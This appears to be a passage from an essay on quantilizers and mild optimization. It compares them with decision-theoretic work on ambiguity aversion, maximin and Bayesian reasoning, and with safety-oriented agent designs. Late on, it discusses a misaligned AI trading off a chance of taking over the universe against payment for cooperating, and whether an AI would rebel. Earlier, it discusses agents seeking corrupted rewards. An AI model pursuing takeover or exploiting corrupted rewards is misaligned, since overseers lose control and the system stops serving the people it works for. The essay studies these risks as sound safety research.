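They also proved that two agents that don't randomize can do almost as badly as possible under the same assumptions. One maximizes observed reward. The other treats observed rewards as evidence about the true ones. But once it has seen every state, it too settles on one, and in some environment consistent with its observations, that state is corrupt. With 1,000 states and at most two corrupt ones, both agents can have a regret of 0.999, while the quantilizing agent's is at most 0.09.

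This comparison is based on how each agent does in its worst environment. The careful agent may do very well in the environments it considers likely, and a designer who shares its beliefs has no reason to prefer the random draw.

### When randomizing gains nothing

Everitt and colleagues say that randomizing "would achieve nothing" if the environment placed the corrupt states at random. Suppose 0.1% of states are corrupt regardless of their observed reward. The top state is then no more likely to be corrupt than any other, and a maximizer averages a true reward of 0.999. With evenly spread rewards, the quantilizing agent averages about 0.983, because randomizing gives up some reward without making it less likely to choose a corrupt state.

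They compare the draw to a precaution in Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm. To sort n items, Quicksort takes a number of steps proportional to n log n on average but n² in the worst case. For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps on average and a trillion in the worst case. Someone who knows the algorithm can write a list that triggers the worst case. If the program shuffles the list before sorting it, no list is reliably slow. Shuffling is pointless if the lists already arrive in random order.

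In the paper's motivating examples, the corrupt states were exactly those the agent preferred, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. This is good reason to distrust the highest scores, but a designer who knew that errors occurred only there could exclude the highest-scoring states instead of randomizing. Randomizing is useful when the errors might be anywhere, including in whichever state the designer picks as a safer alternative.

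What the agent randomizes over also matters. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice between an honest state, with a reward just below 1, and a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth nothing. Suppose one action leads to the honest state and 99 lead to the corrupt one. A soft-max agent, which gives higher-scoring actions higher probabilities, ends up in the corrupt state at least 99% of the time. An agent that picks between the two states with equal probability ends up there half the time. A quantilizer would do no better than soft-max if its γ gave the 100 actions equal probability, because 99 of them lead to the corrupt state.

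The same problem arises with whole policies, because many high-scoring policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version of Everitt and colleagues' agent therefore chooses randomly among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. They describe this version as unsuitable for practical use, since the agent must first evaluate every policy, and its guarantee is often weak because agents spend much of their time traveling between rewarding states.

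The simple version was tested in a small grid world with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs and, for the quantilizing agent, the standard deviation between runs.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning (maximizes observed reward) | Soft-max | Quantilizing agent, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
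| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.13 ± 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.62 ± 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 ± 0.39 |

The grid illustrates the idea but doesn't test the bound, because most tiles are worth only 0.1, so good states are not plentiful. With one goal tile, an even draw between it and the corrupt tile would average 0.45, and the agent did much worse than that. The standard deviations are large, as one would expect from an agent that draws once and stays where it is. Most runs with four goal tiles go well, and a minority earn almost nothing. The guarantee is an average over draws, so it doesn't protect someone who has already had a bad draw.

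### After the draw

In the ten-action example, always taking action 10 would also earn 7.67 against the adversary's best plan, which puts costs of 2.33, 1.33 and 0.33 on the top three actions. Randomizing matters because the adversary then can't gain by changing the plan.

Now suppose the agent draws action 9 and applies the maximin rule again before acting. Action 9 alone guarantees 5, but another draw guarantees 7.67, so the agent draws again. Actions 10 and 8 guarantee only 6 and 4, so it also draws again after those, and it never acts. A penalty of 0.1 per draw doesn't help much, because drawing again still looks better than any action it could take at once. If the draws run out, the agent discards the last result and becomes a maximizer, taking action 10, which guarantees 6.

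*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) describes the same loop for people who toss a coin because they dislike unknown probabilities. After each toss, they want to toss it again.

The loop comes from using a different worst case for each action. The figures 6, 5 and 4 can't all be right, because each is correct only if the adversary has put all 4 units on that action. If the 4 units are on action 9, the three actions are worth 10, 5 and 8. Their average is 7.67, the lowest that any cost function within the budget can produce. The agent also learns nothing about costs from the draw, so action 9 is no more dangerous after it comes up than before.

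### Can a coin toss hedge against ambiguity?

Decision theorists have argued about this kind of protection since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which color they bet on but prefer the urn with known proportions. Howard Raiffa replied that they could toss a fair coin to choose a color and then bet on the unknown urn. The coin would give them a 50% chance of naming the right color whichever ball came out, so they had no reason to prefer the known urn. A quantilizer hedges in the same way by choosing its action at random.

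Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, raises three problems with Raiffa's argument. People may be unable to commit to the result of the toss. In Ellsberg's choice between urns, the experimenter has already set the color, so people have no color to choose by tossing a coin. And the argument works only if the toss removes the uncertainty. Someone who starts from the color of the ball and averages over the coin gets a 50% chance of winning whichever color is drawn, but someone who starts from the coin's result still faces an unknown urn whether it lands heads or tails. Saito considers both views legitimate. In the ten-action example, the draw is worth 7.67 on the first view but only 5 on the second, which is less than the 6 from taking action 10.

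Formal theories differ in the same way. *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 1996) studies people whose beliefs don't follow the usual rule that probabilities add up. Such people may strictly prefer to randomize in one standard framework, where the coin creates known odds for each color of ball, but not in the other, where the coin is one more uncertain event alongside the ball. A preference for randomizing can therefore come from how the theorist models the coin.

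In an earlier paper, *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2011), Saito argues that the timing of the coin toss is crucial. Tossing the coin after the ball is drawn leaves only the coin's known odds, whereas after an earlier toss the person still faces a draw from an urn with unknown odds. In Ke and Zhang's model (*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, 2020), part of the uncertainty is resolved before the person acts and the rest afterwards, so randomizing may remove only some of the ambiguity.

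The ten-action example roughly shows how such a split would affect a quantilizer. If the adversary can hold back part of the budget and spend it after seeing the draw, that part does full damage whichever action comes up, and randomizing protects only against the rest. If the adversary can hold back less than a quarter of the budget, q = 0.3 is still best. Between a quarter and three quarters, the best choice is q = 0.2. Above three quarters, the agent should always take action 10. Saito's 2014 model, which gives each of the two views of the toss a weight, produces the same figures if the weight on the second view equals the share held back. So doubts about whether randomizing protects the agent favor stricter selection, even when the total budget stays the same.

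Experiments show that people often treat an outside random device as a hedge. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) found that about 50% of subjects were strictly ambiguity averse when they made one choice, compared with 25% to 29% when they made several and a die determined which one counted. Rolling the die before or after the draw from the bag made little difference. In a follow-up, the effect persisted even when the experimenters filled the bag of unknown contents after the roll, although the theories of Saito and of Ke and Zhang imply that the roll then gives no protection. These results describe how people choose, but they don't establish when a hedge works.

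### When the costs are set, and who commits

A defender of quantilizers can reply that most hidden costs are fixed before the draw. Whether a drug is poisonous doesn't depend on which drug a random number generator selects. In such cases, Raiffa's way of evaluating the toss is right, and the guarantee of 7.67 holds as long as the agent carries out the result.

The reply fails if somebody can see the draw and respond before the action takes effect. In the previous section, the quantilizer with q = 0.21 deterred the rival firm because no single action was likely enough to be worth guarding. If the firm could see the draw first, it would guard the chosen action every time, and the agent's true value would fall from 0.90 to −0.10. Predicting the agent's random numbers would give the firm the same advantage. Designers who expect opponents therefore have to keep the draw secret until the action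 is complete.

The guarantee also requires commitment, and *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade, 2022) explains why that is hard for an ambiguity-averse person. To follow Raiffa's plan, the person must prefer red after heads and black after tails. But the coin has nothing to do with the urn, so it seems reasonable to keep the same preferences after it lands. Someone who reasons this way knows in advance that they won't follow the plan, so they choose the known odds from the start. The corresponding agent in the ten-action example would take action 10 and guarantee 6. Bade also proves that a person who consistently follows such plans makes choices that an expected-utility maximizer could have made. In the ten-action example, someone who firmly believed the costs were 2.33, 1.33 and 0.33 could also pick among the top three actions at random, but they wouldn't need to.

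Kuzmics and colleagues compared subjects who had to toss a coin in their heads with subjects who could have someone else toss a real one and commit them to the result. Both groups could take a bet with a known 49% chance of winning or bet on a color from an urn with an unknown mix. After watching videos that presented both views of a coin toss, 58% chose the known bet when they could only imagine the toss. Only 23% chose it when the experimenters offered to have a third party toss a coin and place the bet accordingly. The researchers thought of this comparison after seeing the data. The third party also tossed the coin after the balls were drawn, so the difference may reflect this favorable timing as well as the commitment.

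With a quantilizer, the designers can make the commitment themselves. They use the maximin rule once, to choose q, and then install a program that draws an action and carries it out. The program doesn't calculate worst cases, so no such calculation can lead it to draw again. If the designers instead build an agent that applies the maximin rule itself at every step, the redraw problem returns, and they have to prevent the agent from reconsidering after the draw.

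The guarantee also requires the system's operators to commit to the first draw. Suppose an operator in the ten-action example redraws once if the first result isn't action 10. The probability of action 10 then rises from 1/3 to 5/9. The expected score rises from 9 to 9.33, but the worst expected cost rises from 1.33 to 2.22, and the guaranteed value falls to 7.11. If the operator keeps redrawing until action 10 appears, the quantilizer always ends up with the same action a maximizer would choose.

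Operators may have better reasons for rejecting an action, such as a harm that the score omits. Even then, if they reject a share r of all draws and draw again each time, the limit on the density ratio rises from 1/q to 1/(q(1 − r)). Rejecting half of all draws doubles the limit on the expected cost. A veto therefore improves the guarantee only if the operators recognize enough of the harm to offset that increase.

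## Ambiguity aversion or only a guarantee

Designers who fix q in advance and make the agent act on its first draw get the guaranteed value from Taylor's game, but they still need a reason to judge policies by guaranteed value. Ambiguity aversion could be that reason, if it is reasonable.

### Known and unknown odds

*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) describes an experiment of Ellsberg's that uses one urn instead of two. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Suppose a winning bet pays 10. Someone who dislikes unknown odds would prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but would prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences, because the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the opposite.

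These choices also violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected-utility maximization in 1954. If two options have the same result whenever some event occurs, that shared result should make no difference to the choice between them. In the experiment, the preference between the red bet and the blue bet reverses when both also pay on yellow. In their survey of the research, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) call ambiguity aversion ubiquitous in the real world.

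In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits Ellsberg's choices, maxmin expected utility. A person who follows it has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one, and values each option *f* at its lowest expected utility:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

For the urn, C can contain every distribution that gives red a probability of one third.

| Bet | Lowest expected winnings |
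|---|---|
| Red | 3.33 |
| Blue | 0 |
| Blue or yellow | 6.67 |
| Red or yellow | 3.33 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which preferences have this form. Most of their axioms are standard, but two matter most. Under uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between two options never ranks a random mixture of them below either one. Under certainty-independence, mixing both options with the same sure result doesn't change which one the person prefers.

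### A quantilizer as a maxmin agent

The same formula describes the best quantilizer. Let each belief in C be a probability distribution over possible cost functions. A policy's expected value under a belief then depends only on the policy's expected utility and each action's average cost under that belief. If C contains every belief that respects the budget, these average costs can be any non-negative function of the action whose mean under γ is at most k. Taylor's adversary chooses from the same functions, so the lowest expected value is the guaranteed value, E_π[U] − k × M(π), where M(π) is the policy's largest density ratio. A maxmin agent with this set of beliefs would choose the same quantilizer as the designers.

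But Gilboa and Schmeidler deduce C from a person's preferences, and their theorem doesn't require the set to contain every belief the evidence allows. A maxmin designer who is sure that trains have no hidden cost would leave out the beliefs in which they do, and might then choose a policy that isn't a quantilizer. The designer needs both the maxmin rule and the largest possible set to arrive at a quantilizer.

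Later models replace the set's sharp boundary with a penalty. In the version that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini published in 2006, an imaginary opponent may choose any belief but incurs a penalty that depends on the belief. Hansen and Sargent, who use such models in macroeconomics, base the penalty on the belief's KL divergence from a reference model, so their opponent resembles the adversary behind the KL penalty in mild optimization. Strzalecki showed in 2011 that adding the sure-thing principle to the more general axioms yields Hansen and Sargent's version, which therefore can't produce Ellsberg's choices in the one-urn experiment. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey several alternatives to a single prior.

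A charge is useful to designers who don't trust their estimate of k. They could let the adversary impose any average cost *x* under γ, with a charge that rises with *x*. The adversary still does the most damage by concentrating the cost where the density ratio is largest, so the penalty still depends only on M(π) and the best policy is still a quantilizer. In the ten-action example, a charge of x²/0.48 makes the penalty 0.12 × M(π)². The quantilizer with q = 0.3 is still worth 7.67, as it was under the fixed budget of 0.4, but the best choice is now q = 0.4, which is worth 7.75.

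### From ignorance to quantilizing

Someone who wants to derive quantilizers from ignorance about hidden costs needs three premises:

1. Nobody can give probabilities to the hidden costs.
2. The designers know only that no cost is negative and that the average under γ is at most k.
3. People in that position should maximize guaranteed value.

If all of these are true, Taylor's theorem completes the argument. But it assumes the maximin rule, so it can't support the third premise.

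Much depends on the rule when, for example, an agent has to take one of two actions. γ takes a safe action 99% of the time and a bold one 1% of the time. The safe action scores 0 and the bold one scores 1. With k = 0.02, the bold action's hidden cost can be anything from 0 to 2, and the safe action's can be at most about 0.02.

If the agent takes the bold action with a probability *p* of at least 1%, the adversary does best to put the whole budget there. The guaranteed value is

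p − 2p = −p

Lowering *p* therefore raises the guaranteed value until *p* reaches 1%, where the agent imitates γ. Below 1%, the safe action has the larger density ratio, and the guaranteed value falls. So the maximin rule is to take the bold action 1% of the time.

Minimax regret, another rule for decisions without probabilities, compares a policy with the best action for each possible cost function and minimizes the largest shortfall. If the bold action has no hidden cost and the safe one has the maximum, the shortfall is 1.02 × (1 − *p*). If the bold action costs 2, the shortfall is *p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.505. A Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to the costs and maximizes expected value, always takes the bold action if its expected cost exceeds the safe action's by less than 1, and never takes it if the difference is more than 1.

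| Rule | Probability of the bold action | Guaranteed value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1% | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Minimax regret | 50.5% | −0.505 | 0.505 |
| Bayesian who expects a low cost | 100% | −1 | 1 |
| Bayesian who expects a high cost | 0% | −0.02 | 1.02 |

Maximin and minimax regret are both applied under the same ignorance but give very different answers, and they disagree even more for smaller budgets. At k = 0.0101, minimax regret selects the bold action 99% of the time, while maximin still selects it 1% of the time. At k = 0.0099, maximin selects it every time. A change of 0.0002 in the estimated budget moves the maximin choice from imitating γ to maximizing the score. Anyone who defends mild optimization on maximin grounds has to accept this jump too.

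### Can designers do without probabilities?

Gilboa and colleagues give the best-known defense of refusing to choose a prior. They imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and ask for the probability that all cydophines are abordites. Someone who knows neither word could answer 50%. They would then have to decide whether semi-cydophines are abordites with the same probability, and whether to spread the probability of a cydophine's color over color words or over the visible spectrum. Any answer would be logically consistent, but choosing one arbitrarily and insisting on it would be irrational.

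They make the same point about a health official who has to decide on a vaccine that prevents some deaths and causes others, at unknown rates. An arbitrary prior would lead to a decision but wouldn't justify that decision to bereaved parents. An agent's designers may be in a similar position if the score omits something that nobody has thought of.

Savage's axioms apply to a list of possible states of the world, each of which must give the result of every option, including those nobody takes. Gilboa and colleagues think people have less reason to obey the axioms when a theorist has constructed such a list and nobody will ever learn which state is real. In the case of quantilizers, the hidden cost function is a state of this kind. It gives a cost for every action, but after the agent acts, the designers can at most learn the cost of the action it took.

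None of this establishes the maximin rule, and Gilboa and colleagues don't say that it does. They mention two ways of deciding without a justified prior: planning for the worst case, or keeping to a default, such as common medical practice or not going to war, unless there is good reason to abandon it. They regard both as less than perfectly rational. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a recent essay against precise probabilities, also separates beliefs from decision rules, arguing that a counterintuitive rule is no reason for ad hoc changes to one's beliefs. A designer can therefore accept that hidden costs have no probabilities and still reject maximin.

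For an agent's designers, the natural default is imitation. They could insist on keeping it unless another policy is better under every belief that respects the budget. A unit of budget on an action reduces the agent's value by π(a)/γ(a) and imitation's by 1. The adversary can therefore reduce the agent's lead over imitation by at most k × (M(π) − 1), which makes the smallest possible lead

**G(π) − G(γ)**

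where G is the guaranteed value. In the ten-action example, the quantilizer with q = 0.3 beats imitation by at least 7.67 − 5.1 = 2.57, however the costs fall within the budget. People who hold quite different beliefs about the costs can therefore all agree to replace imitation with this quantilizer, and none of them has to be ambiguity averse.

People who maximize expected value won't all choose the quantilizer, because they may have different beliefs about the hidden costs. If there are none, always taking the top action is worth 10 and the quantilizer is worth 9. If the whole cost falls on the top action, they are worth 6 and 7.67. Ambiguity aversion is therefore needed to justify optimizing less than a maximizer would when the budget is the only evidence, but it isn't needed to justify optimizing more than imitation does.

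### What a maximin designer has to believe

The macroeconomist Christopher Sims is much more critical of the maximin rule. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), he calls it an appealing shortcut to expected-utility decisions and denies that it improves on them. He sees no reason to recommend that policymakers deliberately violate the sure-thing principle. But he thinks the rule can be useful for generating priors. Decision-makers can work out what someone would have to believe to make the maximin choice, and reject that choice if the beliefs make no sense.

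The journey example fails this test. With k = 8.3, the maximin planner chooses at random among every plan except the ordinary train. A Bayesian would be willing to do that only if the parachute, the helicopter, the car and the express train were all equally good on average. To fit the budget, their hidden costs would have to be close to 60, 40, 20 and 0. Someone who thinks parachuting onto a hotel roof is much worse than a helicopter ride can't accept these figures. The implied costs depend only on the scores and the budget, so knowledge about parachutes doesn't affect them.

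Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, applied a similar test to four models that the European Central Bank used. Guarding against the worst of the four reduced expected performance only moderately. But the priors that would justify this policy put heavy weight on one model. A central banker could decide whether that model deserved so much weight.

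Sims also complained that studies of robust monetary policy carefully allowed for errors in a model's coefficients but took for granted the answers to more important open questions, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and how easily an economy can fall into a deflationary spiral. He worried that the language of robustness would draw attention away from those questions. Designers could make the same mistake by solving for the best q to two decimal places while simply assuming that no hidden cost is negative.

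He also warns that people who apply maximin separately to each decision can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a company runs three machines in the ten-action example, and each always takes a different one of the top three actions. The hidden costs of all ten actions add up to at most 4. An insurer offers to cover any one machine's hidden cost for 3.9. Any one machine might bear the full cost of 4, so a company that applies maximin to each machine separately buys all three policies. It pays 11.7 and can't get back more than 4. A Bayesian company would never pay 11.7, because its expected costs for the three actions would add up to at most 4. A maximin company can avoid the loss too, but only by considering all three machines together.

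### Sunk costs and unwanted information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that ambiguity aversion looks reasonable only until people have to make several decisions in a row. One example from their earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), can be adapted to the 90-ball urn. A person can pay 3 in advance for a prize of 10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the person learns this and can then bet on red or blue.

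A maxmin person pays the 3 and plans to bet on blue, since the two prizes together cover "blue or yellow" and guarantee 6.67 − 3 = 3.67 on average. If the price were 4, the person would refuse and plan to bet on red, which guarantees 3.33. Once someone announces that the ball isn't yellow, a person who sticks to the plan bets on blue after paying and on red after refusing. The bets are the same in both cases except for the money already spent, a sunk cost that economists teach students to ignore.

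People who reconsider after the announcement avoid this problem, but they may then be willing to give something up to avoid information. A maximin agent can be too. Suppose a sensor can tell the agent in the ten-action example which of two equally common situations it is in. The scores are the same in both, and the designers know only that the hidden cost averages at most 0.4 across the two. Without the sensor, the agent chooses q = 0.3 and guarantees 7.67. After either reading, though, all of the hidden cost might fall in the situation it is in, which would make the average there 0.8, so it switches to q = 0.4. This plan guarantees only 7.5 when evaluated before the reading, so an agent that can predict its own reaction would give up as much as 0.17 to keep the sensor off.

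Al-Najjar and Weinstein think anyone who notices such consequences in their own choices should be embarrassed and reconsider. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the embarrassment is a matter of taste. He accepts that nobody should choose an option that is worse in every state. Otherwise, a theory of ambiguity can have any two of the following, but not all three in full:

- It allows every kind of attitude to ambiguity.
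- People make each choice by looking only at what can still happen.
- People carry out the plans that they thought best at the start.

He also denies that ambiguity-averse people dislike information as such. Information has a positive value for them, but avoiding it can be a way to commit to a plan, and sometimes the commitment is worth more than the information. The sensor example supports him. If the designers fix q at 0.3 regardless of the reading, the agent has no reason to keep the sensor off. The problem also disappears if the designers have evidence that the average is at most 0.4 in each situation separately.

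Siniscalchi's reply is weaker for an agent that must keep making maximin decisions in new situations, because the agent would need a commitment for each one.

Such an agent may also fail to learn. If its set of beliefs is large enough, it includes some that no evidence can change, and these can keep determining the worst case. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a short article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, calls this "inertia". A call-center agent with every belief in its set could observe a million harmless answers and still expect the worst from the next one, because one of its beliefs puts all the harm there. Designers avoid this by updating k themselves, but they must then accept that experience makes some beliefs about hidden costs less credible.

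### Bayesian reasons to hold back

Because the cost bound holds for every non-negative cost function, it also holds on average under any belief about which function is the true one. If a Bayesian designer expects γ's actions to cost 0.5 on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most 5. The designer can weigh this limit against the expected benefits, and the agent only draws from its pool, so neither has to be ambiguity averse. The limit is especially useful when the designer has beliefs about the costs but cannot write them into the score.

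A Bayesian may also have a direct reason to distrust high scores. Suppose the true values of ten actions and the errors in their scores are all independent, with averages of zero and standard deviations of 1. The highest score averages about 2.18, but that action's true value averages only 1.09, because the action with the highest score usually has a positive error. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It doesn't require an adversary or an unusual distribution of errors.

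On its own, the optimizer's curse is a reason to expect less from the chosen action, but not a reason to optimize less. In this example, a Bayesian halves every score, which leaves the same action at the top. The choice can change when some scores are less reliable than others. If a strange plan scores 4 and its error has a standard deviation of 3, its expected true value is only 0.4. An ordinary plan that scores 2, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, has an expected true value of 1.6. The Bayesian takes the ordinary plan every time instead of drawing at random from the top of the ranking.

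A real opponent can give a Bayesian a reason to quantilize. Suppose there is a probability *w* that somebody will see the policy and then spend the whole budget where it does the most damage, and that otherwise there are no hidden costs. A policy's expected value is then

E_π[U] − w × k × M(π)

This is the guaranteed value for a budget of *wk*, so the best policy is a quantilizer. In the ten-action example with k = 0.4, q = 0.2 is best if there is an even chance of an opponent. If the chance is below a quarter, the designer should always take the top action. When q = 0.2 is best, this designer strictly prefers a random draw to any fixed action. A Bayesian never has that preference when the costs are independent of the policy.

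Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices in a similar way. Outside the laboratory, people who offer bets often know more than those who accept them, or can change the odds. Caution is sensible in these situations, and people may keep the habit when they bet on urns that nobody can manipulate. If this explanation is right, a designer should ask how likely a real opponent is before planning for the worst case.

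Sometimes the possible opponent is the AI system itself. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who delegates to an AI and must choose a design without knowing whether the AI is aligned. Each design has a worst-case and a best-case payoff, and some designs on the efficient frontier maximize a weighted sum of the two. If the best case for a quantilizer is that there are no hidden costs, giving the worst case a weight of *w* has the same effect as the probability *w* above. One can't tell from the designer's choice alone whether *w* is a probability or a degree of pessimism.

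### Making the agent itself ambiguity averse

Designers don't have to share the attitudes they give an agent. Sims criticizes Hansen and Sargent for recommending to policymakers the same maximin behavior that they attribute to the private citizens in their models. In AI design, a Bayesian designer can choose to build a maximin agent because it is likely to behave well.

Cohen and Hutter proposed such an agent in 2020. It keeps a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of them. A single parameter sets how many models it considers and therefore how pessimistic it is. It can also hand control to a mentor, such as a human. They prove that, given an assumption about the available models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. Over time, it performs at least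 about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Unlike a quantilizer, this agent is ambiguity averse by design, because it looks for the worst case every time it chooses a policy.

A more recent proposal gets similar results from an agent that maximizes expected reward. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Once the paper's version of AIXI expects high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar situations where it can't rule out low ones. It sometimes lets one of several mentors act instead, and it does nearly as well as an adaptive choice of the best mentor. The paper proves that only a mentor can trigger a simple unprecedented event. So this kind of caution doesn't require a maximin rule, although it depends heavily on how designers set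 the agent's beliefs and rewards.

The two descriptions can fit the same agent. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, and theorists sometimes treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that treating it as total ignorance is just as natural. According to *AIXI with general utility functions*, a forum post about this work, the ignorance reading can reproduce the usual value function when rewards are never negative. An agent defined as a Bayesian ideal can therefore also count as a maximin agent. The post adds that any use for safety is a long way off.

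*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* makes the most direct recent case for ambiguity aversion as a safety property. It argues that maximin is relevant to safety because a maximin agent pursues a guaranteed minimum instead of a predicted average. In its main test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better machine is also a trap that occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse case without assigning a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the machine with the higher expected reward. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy.

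| World | Agent | Median total regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% chance of being risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% chance of being risky | Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% chance of being risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% chance of being risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% chance of being risky | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Maximin protects the agent from a badly mistaken prior but makes it give up a lot of reward when the world is probably safe. If the medians are a fair guide, a Bayesian designer who thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that the reassuring prior is badly wrong should prefer the infra-Bayesian agent to a Bayesian one.

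The mistaken prior was also extreme. The regret figures imply that the trap goes off about 1% of the time, which makes the better machine worth avoiding once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%. A Bayesian agent that initially assigned a 10% probability to a risky world would have avoided it too. The experiment therefore supports avoiding overconfident priors as much as it supports maximin.

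Designers could also give an agent an unusual attitude to known risks. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the last. In its main example, a misaligned AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of taking over the universe, so people could pay it to cooperate. Forethought admits that this preference may look silly but points out that an AI's attitude to risk doesn't have to make sense to its designers.

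Ambiguity aversion might not help with such a deal. An AI that dislikes unknown odds would be less inclined to rebel if it couldn't estimate its chance of success. But it might also distrust the offer of payment, because it can't estimate how likely people are to keep their word. The result would depend on which probability it considered less certain.

Some language models already prefer known odds. *Sparks of Rationality (2026)* offered several open-weight models a choice between a bet with even odds and a bet on an urn with unknown proportions. Most chose the known odds almost every time, far more often than people typically do. Steering two of the models toward sadness made them less averse to the urn. A designer who wanted to rely on this preference would have to show that it is stable and that it extends from bets on urns to actions with hidden costs.
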